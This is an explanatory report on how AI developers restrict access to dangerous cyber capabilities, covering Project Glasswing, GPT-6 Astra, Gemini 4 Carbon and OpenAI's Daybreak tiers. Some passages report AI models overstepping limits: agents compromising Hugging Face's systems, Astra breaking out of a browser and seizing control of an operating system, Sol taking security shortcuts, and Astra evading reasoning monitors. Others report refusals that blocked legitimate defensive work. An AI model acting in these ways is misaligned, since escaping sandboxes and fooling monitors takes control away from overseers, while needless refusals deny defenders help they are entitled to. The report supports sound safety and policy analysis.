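# Controlled Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities through Partnerships, Customer Routing and Staged Release

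## How developers control who can use a dangerous capability

AI developers control access to a dangerous capability by deciding who may use it and on what terms. The practice spread in 2026 and applies mainly to finding and exploiting software flaws, and to expert help with biology that could be used in a weapon. These capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. A model that finds a software flaw can help a programmer fix it or a criminal exploit it, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now decide customer by customer, and sometimes request by request, who gets the full capability.

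One rule for everybody does not work because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Suppose someone pastes a program into a chat window and types "find the vulnerabilities in this code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do what its owner never intended. The program's maintainer would make this request to fix the flaws, while an intruder would make it to exploit them. Both could be asking about the same program, since much of the world's software has public source code. OpenAI gives nearly this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith work.

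If a model refuses everyone, defenders lose a tool, while attackers can turn to a free model slightly behind the best, a stolen model or, with a state's resources, one built domestically. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the result an "offensive overhang", in which attackers have a capability that defenders lack. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond other available means. When uplift is small, refusing everyone mostly deprives defenders of a tool.

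Giving everyone access to a dangerous capability fails because attackers tend to move faster than defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that attackers have direct financial and strategic reasons to adopt these tools and face few obstacles, while hospitals and utilities have to keep their systems running around the clock and cannot install every patch as it arrives. If both sides get the same model at the same time, attackers will probably benefit more in the first month.

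Developers can't decide whether to allow a request from its wording alone, so they also consider who is asking, what the account has done before, and whose software the request concerns. They may instead try to give defenders a head start, a period when defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have.

### Seven routes to a model

An access pathway is how a user reaches a capability. The pathways below are ordered from most closed to most open, and differ mainly in what the developer can still see, change or withdraw once someone is using the model.

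With internal use, only the developer's staff run the model, and the company can record everything, retrain the model or switch it off. Internal use is still not entirely safe, because a capable model can do damage without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's agents compromised the systems of an outside firm, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test.

Developers next give access to government testers, such as the American and British AI safety institutes, which examined a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. If the testers work through the developer's servers, the developer can log their queries and cut off their access. If they run a copy on their own machines, the developer learns only what they choose to report. *Asymmetry by Design* says that access to the most dangerous capabilities might stop at this stage, with only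 the developer and governments having it.

In a partner programme, the developer gives selected organisations a model that others cannot use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began with a dozen large technology firms, is the best-known case. The developer can monitor the traffic, replace the model with a newer version and cut a partner off. It has more difficulty seeing what the partner's staff do with the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether people share their screens or passwords.

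Under verified access, a developer gives a less restricted model to applicants who prove their identity and purpose against stated criteria, rather than picking users by hand. Examples include OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. How much the developer can see of these customers' use depends partly on their contracts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps 30 days of data from its Mythos models, which have the fewest restrictions, so that it can monitor them for safety. Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, eligible security customers who already have zero data retention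 can keep it, so Anthropic may have the least information about how its most permissive models are used.

A developer can also sell a finished product that returns only results. A code scanner's customer, for example, receives a list of flaws but never instructs the model directly. Anthropic runs one such security product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5.2. *Asymmetry by Design* sketches a stronger version, in which the operator keeps a very capable system to itself and stages mock attacks on clients' networks as a service. The developer controls both the task and the model and can change either at any time. However, it cannot recall results the customer already has, and a list of unrepaired flaws can be used for attack as well as defense.

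With general release, anyone can sign up, so developers mostly control which requests the model answers rather than who uses it. Their main tool is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that flags risky requests or outputs so that the developer can block or reroute them. Developers usually set it to err on the side of caution, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These deliberately blocked requests are called the safety margin. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of harmful tasks. Rerouting a flagged request is a form of customer routing, which sends a customer or a single request to a particular model, tier or product according to identity, purpose and risk. In fallback, a weaker model answers a request that a stronger one isn't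 allowed to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. The developer of a publicly available model like this can tighten a classifier or close an account the same day, but may have little idea who its users are.

The last type is open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The developer can no longer control who uses the model, see how they use it or withdraw their copies. It can publish an improved version, but the old copies keep working, and Solaiman notes that users can more easily weaken or disable the filters. A model can also become open-weight by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

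Staged release means widening access to a model in steps. The developer can delay each step, but can reverse it only while it keeps the weights private. In the first well-known staged release, the developer released the weights, so it could not reverse those steps.

### From GPT-2 to differential access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a passage of text in fluent English, but declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions that month, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Larger versions wrote more coherently, and OpenAI wanted to learn from each before releasing the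 next. Meanwhile, it gave four research groups early access to the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

The partners' findings influenced the final stage of GPT-2's release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found discussion of misuse on public forums but no strong evidence of actual misuse. By then, students at Brown University had published a similar model.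 Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, concluded that withholding the model would no longer stop anyone with enough motivation.

It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay did any good. The absence of visible misuse could equally mean that the delay worked or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. Forums also mostly reveal unskilled actors, and OpenAI admitted that it could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals.

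In June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The reasons it gave at the time were partly commercial: sales would pay for research, smaller firms could not have run so large a model themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

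*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the theory for letting people use an AI system without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as a model's refusal to do certain tasks, and others are procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the system, since anyone who can do either can remove the use controls.

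Shevlane argues against merely withholding some of the information, because there is no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough to do good but too little to do harm. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People either could not use it at all or found substitute code online and could use it fully. Shevlane also classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because OpenAI could neither monitor nor revoke a version once it was out.

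Structured access gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user use the tool freely but gives them no say over how others use it, and that a real say would require government rules or an independent body overseeing the developer.

A year later Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (people use the model only through the developer's own page or app), API, downloadable and fully open, where the training data and code are public as well. Outsiders can audit and study a system better as it moves towards the open end, and the developer can control its risks less. Gating, the screening of users, is a separate choice that a developer can combine with several levels, though it works badly for downloads, because one approved person can pass the file on. (Staged release fits awkwardly into the list. It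 describes a schedule, while the other levels describe a place.)

Both frameworks are mainly about limiting harm without cutting off all access. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes "differential access", which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Under this approach, shutting defenders out is also a mistake. Who should get access depends on how capable the model is, how well a given defender can use and guard it, and how much others depend on that defender. To rate a model's capability, the paper borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The rating is the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5.

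Promote Access is for capabilities with low scores and can include open weights and subsidies for adoption. Manage Access is for those in the middle of the range and sorts users into tiers. In the paper's example, makers of operating systems and major security vendors get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can have it write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not plan an attack on a named target. Everybody else gets the ordinary, restricted model. Deny by Default is for capabilities that would, for example, let a poorly funded hacker do what otherwise only a state could, though a few defenders still get access. The paper acknowledges that restricting access delays honest users with paperwork and widens the gap between rich organisations and the water utilities and schools that attackers already favour. There are no sharp boundaries between the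 three approaches, and the developer decides where each begins.

### What sets the restrictions off

A developer's own safety framework usually determines when it restricts access to a capability. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

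Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can write working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal. In biology, a model is High if it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat that the novice could not have made with the tools of 2021.

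To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on a variant that almost never refuses, because the aim is to measure what a determined misuser could extract. If the score is above a preset mark, the model may have crossed the threshold, and experts can then look more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical must meet the same requirement during development.

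OpenAI can support that judgement by arguing that malicious users will not get the model to help them, even with jailbreaks; that monitoring will catch them before they do serious damage; or that the people with access will not misuse the model. "Trust-based access" is the framework's term for the third argument, through which a test result can lead OpenAI to limit who gets the model. The framework does not require any particular argument, so a developer that doubts its classifiers can still make its case by restricting access, which is probably quicker than fixing the classifiers.

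One weakness of the scheme is that OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and makes the decision. Another is that the framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival. The models have also improved quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, after which the company began to plan as though every new model might be High.

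### The events of 2026

- 5 February: OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber. In the same month it deploys the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity.
- April: Anthropic introduces Claude Mythos Preview, which goes to the partners in Project Glasswing.
- June: US export controls interrupt access to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later restores it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.
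- 11 August: TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports new Blue and Red tiers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work.
- 18 August: OpenAI discloses that its coming model Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework.
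- 1 September: OpenAI confirms the Critical rating, still using the 2025 definition, and plans to open Astra's advanced security functions to a group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue afterwards.
- 5 November: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers, as reported by Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

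People who have followed these events hold five main views about how such access should work. Some would give the strongest models to chosen defenders first, so that they can fix widely used software before attackers catch up. Others object to hand-picking and would admit anyone who passes verification. A third group favours general release, with a weaker model answering the dangerous requests. A fourth wants governments to approve releases and customers, because they think a company should not make such decisions alone. A fifth distrusts private gatekeepers altogether and argues for wider access.

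## The case for giving chosen defenders the model first

A developer whose new model turns out to be very good at breaking into software can sell it to everyone, lock it away or lend it to people who repair software. The argument for lending it has four premises:

1. Other developers will soon have models that find and exploit flaws just as well, and some may release them without safeguards.
2. Defenders who get such a model before then can repair many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise use.
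3. A developer can vet and watch a few dozen organisations, which it could not do with millions of users.
4. A repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including people who never touch the model.

The developer should therefore start with the organisations whose software most people depend on. All four premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that early access should go where it prevents the most harm, even if the developer turns away people whose purposes are just as honest.

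Most of the urgency comes from the first premise. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for security. The flaw had been there for 27 years, and it let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. A flaw does little harm while nobody knows about it, but repairing it becomes urgent when someone else is about to get a tool that can find it too. If nobody else were close to having such a tool, the safest course would be to give no one access to the model.

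On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. At least one rival had such a model sooner. OpenAI was testing its Astra model by August, and it said in September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But OpenAI released Astra with safeguards, so this case doesn't support the prediction about releases without them.

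Anthropic's evidence for the second premise came from its own testing. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. It was also far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but wrote working exploits for them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

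Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes those figures and finds the caution justified, though he grants that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. Willison, an independent software developer, checked OpenBSD's public records and found the repair, made three weeks earlier in code that was mostly 25 to 27 years old. He also quotes maintainers of the Linux kernel and the open-source project curl, who had recently begun to receive many good AI-written reports of flaws. Most of those reports probably came from models already on sale. If so, outsiders had some of this capability before Anthropic gave anyone early access to Mythos.

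None of this shows that defenders fix the flaws they find. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck.

The third premise weakens as the group grows. Microsoft counts as one partner but has many employees who might log in, so watching fifty organisations is much harder than watching fifty people. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. No company can hand-pick that many, so even on its supporters' terms the argument justifies hand-picking only as a first stage.

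The fourth premise is strongest for shared software such as Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It is weak for code that a hospital or water utility wrote for itself, and for anyone slow to install the fix.

### Project Glasswing

The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos model in March 2026, when Fortune reported on a draft blog post that the company had accidentally exposed. In the draft, Anthropic called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security firms fell 5% to 11%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

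On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them on a less risky Opus model. Until then, Mythos Preview would go to the partners in Project Glasswing, many of whom had already been using it for several weeks.

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), and three sell network or security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The others are the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than forty organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. It said it chose the partners because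 their systems make up a very large part of the world's shared "attack surface", meaning all the places where an intruder could try to get in. It gave no scoring system or cut-off. It invited only maintainers of open-source software to apply for access, through a separate programme.

Partners paid nothing at first. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if fifty organisations shared them evenly. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). That is two and a half times the price of Anthropic's later public model, Fable 5, which costs $10 and $50 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the findings.

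Anthropic expected the partners to search their code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and stage mock break-ins. They could scan both their own software and open-source projects. An online summary of the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests), also titled *Project Glasswing*, adds that partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so this rule kept them from using it for other work.

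Secrecy caused the first public dispute. The partners' agreements contained confidentiality clauses, and the US congressman Josh Gottheimer objected in a letter to Anthropic, which his office quotes in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. He complained that Anthropic had admitted about forty companies, leaving out many vulnerable ones, and had barred those it admitted from telling anyone else about the critical flaws they found. Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. Techzine reports that they were worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Both accounts may be accurate, but it made no difference to companies outside the programme who had wanted the clauses.

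In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). They may now talk to other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure, the custom of giving a program's maintainer time to fix a flaw before publicising it. The new terms fit the case for early access better, because if a partner finds a flaw in a component that many other firms use but may not mention it, only that partner benefits from the head start.

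The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The company was filling gaps in its coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of the new participants were vendors whose code many other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

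This time Anthropic came closer to stating a criterion. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. It also offered the search tools it had built for Glasswing to trusted security teams outside the programme that requested them.

Members then moved to Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) that the programme was meant to give defenders a "window of time" to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. By then the company was working with the US government to expand Glasswing, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security controls.

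On 6 October Anthropic announced that existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which any qualifying security team can apply to join. Glasswing had run for six months as a separate programme with hand-picked members.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed its model, Astra, before it chose anyone to receive it. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it first said that the model might warrant a Critical rating, after a few days of test results so strong that it could not rule one out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set automated monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI voluntarily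 told the White House about the delay, and that this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

Further tests settled the rating. Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI therefore had to show before release that its safeguards dealt with both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

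OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks by malicious users, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested for unauthorised actions by giving models very hard hacking tasks in which the surrounding security infrastructure offered a shortcut. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to take the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release.

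According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow "in the coming days". Plus subscribers soon got access, but only in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and the coding tool Codex, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI left Astra off in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces until the customer's administrators turned it on.

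The advanced cybersecurity functions stayed on their separate schedule, with alpha testers getting access before Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the limits, saying that without safeguards the same functions could make attackers more effective.

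OpenAI stated the conditions for the first stage of release much more clearly than those for later stages. Its framework required adequate safeguards before anyone outside the company received Astra. It announced that paying users would get access some days after selected organisations. Its 1 September announcement gave no test score, incident rate or date for the move from alpha testers to Daybreak Blue.

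### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google had set up a partner programme, Fairwind, on 2 September, initially for a smaller security model called Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) makes nearly the same head-start argument as Anthropic, that early access gives trusted defenders an "adaptation window" to harden their systems before bad actors can exploit the new capabilities. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. Fairwind launched with more than 650 partners, about thirteen times as many as Glasswing.

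Google checks the security history and ethical record of applicants for membership, and partners may not share or resell access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Only a partner's internal security staff may use the security models, and the partner must track who does.

On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that it said was better than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, at finding flaws, judging whether attackers could exploit them and writing repairs. Argon had reached paying users only two weeks earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. Google limited it at first to some of the defenders in Fairwind and planned to add other trusted partners gradually. Google said it was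 doing this to gather feedback and refine the safeguards before opening Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*).

The defenders in Fairwind had Gemini 4 Carbon for less than two weeks before its wider release. On the day the model was announced, Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that Fairwind members would get it later that week. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that it was being released to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. The consumers who got it were subscribers to AI Ultra, a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

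### Safety stage or sales plan

Developers also release models gradually for reasons unrelated to danger. They may have too few chips to serve everyone, or want famous customers to praise the product before the public sees it. In the first week, these releases look the same to outsiders as those staged for safety, because both start with a short list of organisations and a promise of wider access.

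A stage of a release is a safety stage if waiting reduces a particular danger. The developer should then be able to say in advance what has to happen before access widens, and a bad result should be able to delay the next stage. The first users should be people who can reduce the danger, by repairing software or testing safeguards, and they should have enough time to do it. A stage set by limited capacity ends when there are enough servers, and a commercial stage tends to admit people in order of what they pay or how much their endorsement is worth. One stage can serve several of these purposes.

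Glasswing does well by this standard. Anthropic named the missing safeguards as the obstacle to general release, mostly chose partners who could repair important software, and gave them months to do it. But there may have been other motives. The high price suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run, so a shortage of computing power may also have been a reason to start small. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were partners, also offered the model to other participants through their cloud services.

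Anthropic also decided for itself when its condition for general release was met. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release. It released Fable 5 to the public before the end of the month. The release can be reconciled with the earlier statement because Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5 gave up much of the precision by blocking all dual-use cyber work. Defenders outside the programme got the new model but could not use it for the dual-use work they would have needed.

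Astra's August delay looks like a genuine safety stage, since it followed from a rule OpenAI had already published and set the company back in a close race. The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in other tests.

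The few days between release to selected organisations and release to paying customers look more like an ordinary gradual launch than a head start for defenders. Semafor describes the purpose as letting businesses address vulnerabilities, but a few days is too short to repair much, and Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*, reports that the early users included the design-software company Canva. The separate limits on advanced cyber functions fit the safety explanation better. However, OpenAI has not published a condition for loosening them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a delay means that it has found a problem or has not got round to making the change.

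Carbon is the hardest to classify. Google picked suitable people and gave a safety reason, but less than two weeks gives an organisation very little time to find flaws, write repairs and install them. Flynn claims that Google's tools cut the time to produce a repair from weeks to minutes, which would make a fortnight more useful, although installing repairs on live systems still takes as long as before. The wait makes more sense as a trial of the safeguards, but the strength of that explanation depends on what Google learned from the defenders and whether it changed anything as a result. Among consumers, Google reserved Carbon for Ultra subscribers. This sorts people by what they pay, and it is hard to see what danger that reduces.

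### Who picks the defenders

Gottheimer complained about secrecy, which Anthropic dealt with, and about the selection of partners. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners. Its importance explains why Anthropic would include it, but other banks are important too, and their customers need the same protection from theft. A company that chooses fifty organisations in private will make some choices that it cannot justify over similar organisations it left out.

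Anthropic's best reply is that it chose partners mainly for the software they could help repair. When the Linux Foundation helps to repair Linux, a bank outside the programme gets the repair like everyone else, so exclusion harms it less than it seems to. The figure of 100 million people makes this criterion more specific, but it is Anthropic's own estimate and applies only to "most" partners, so nobody outside the company can use it to check a particular decision. The reply is also weaker for a bank whose vulnerabilities are in code it wrote itself.

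Google responds to this criticism by publishing the classes of organisation it puts first, letting others apply through its cloud sales teams and saying what it checks. Any Google Cloud customer can also use its repair tool, CodeMender, with publicly available models. But applicants have to become customers if they aren't already, which is a strange requirement if the aim is to protect the organisations that matter most.

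Both companies also present selection as temporary. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be better placed to run large security projects of this kind. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a programme with open applications, so defenders no longer had to be hand-picked to join.

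## The case for opening access to anyone who passes verification

Much of the world's software depends on people an AI company has not heard of, such as a hospital's two-person security team or a volunteer who maintains a small library that thousands of programs use. If the company picks defenders by hand, it will leave these people out. When OpenAI introduced a security model called GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it argued that no company should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to base access on objective criteria, identity checks and signs of trust, and to automate as much of the process as it could.

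Part of the argument is fairness. A bank left off a developer's private list can't find out why. If the rules are public, the bank can read them, meet them and apply, and outsiders can object to a particular rule. The developer can still refuse applicants, but others can check those refusals against the published rules.

Hand-picking cannot reach the hundreds of thousands of defenders whom Anthropic expects to need these tools, but an identity check works the same way however many people apply. If other providers will soon offer similar models, as OpenAI also expected in February, defenders still on a waiting list by then will have missed the head start.

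People who favour hand-picking could accept most of this, since they also want wider access in the end. They disagree with supporters of verified access about what a developer should know before it hands over a dangerous capability. When Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners, it judged how much good each could do with the model. Under verified access, the developer mainly checks that applicants are who they say they are and do the work they claim to do. The case for verified access therefore holds only if misuse is rare enough that the benefit of the flaws repaired by thousands of small defenders outweighs the damage done by the few who cheat.

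### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and automated monitors watched for suspicious activity. Either safeguard could stop a security professional, and the pilot was meant to reduce this friction for people who had proved their identity. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme, so OpenAI still selected some users by hand from the start. It also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing open-source software and critical infrastructure. By October it was offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

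OpenAI followed GPT-5.4-Cyber with GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to illustrate the three levels of access that then existed. The first was for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender might want one to check that a repair works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version of React a site is running. With trusted access, the same model built a vulnerable practice server and wrote the exploit.

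The second request was to try the exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the address and tested it on the practice server.

The second request doesn't show that the user owns the web address or has permission to attack it. GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead because OpenAI has already vetted the account. Under verified access in general, the developer makes most of the judgement once, about a person or organisation, and the model then gives them the benefit of the doubt on requests it would otherwise refuse.

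A verified account is worth stealing because a thief who logs in gets all the access its owner was granted after submitting documents. OpenAI therefore required individuals who used its most permissive models to adopt stronger login protection from 1 June. Organisations could instead declare that their own login system resisted phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to capture passwords. OpenAI also continued to block some activities under trusted access, including stealing passwords, hiding inside a network and breaking into other people's systems.

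On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and OpenAI recommends it for most security teams. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work and is meant for people who write exploits or carry out authorised break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models, so the problem was not limited to one company's badly tuned filter.

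### How often the models answer

OpenAI launched the tiers together with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol with further security training. To show the difference, it built an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model goes along with advanced security requests. They include getting around a login, gaining an administrator's powers from an ordinary account, and combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

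| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes surprisingly little difference on these requests. According to the announcement, it removes the system-level guardrails, which are filters outside the model that screen requests about cybersecurity, but Sol's own training still leads it to refuse. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Sol refuses with or without Blue, and so does GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber helps because OpenAI retrained the model.

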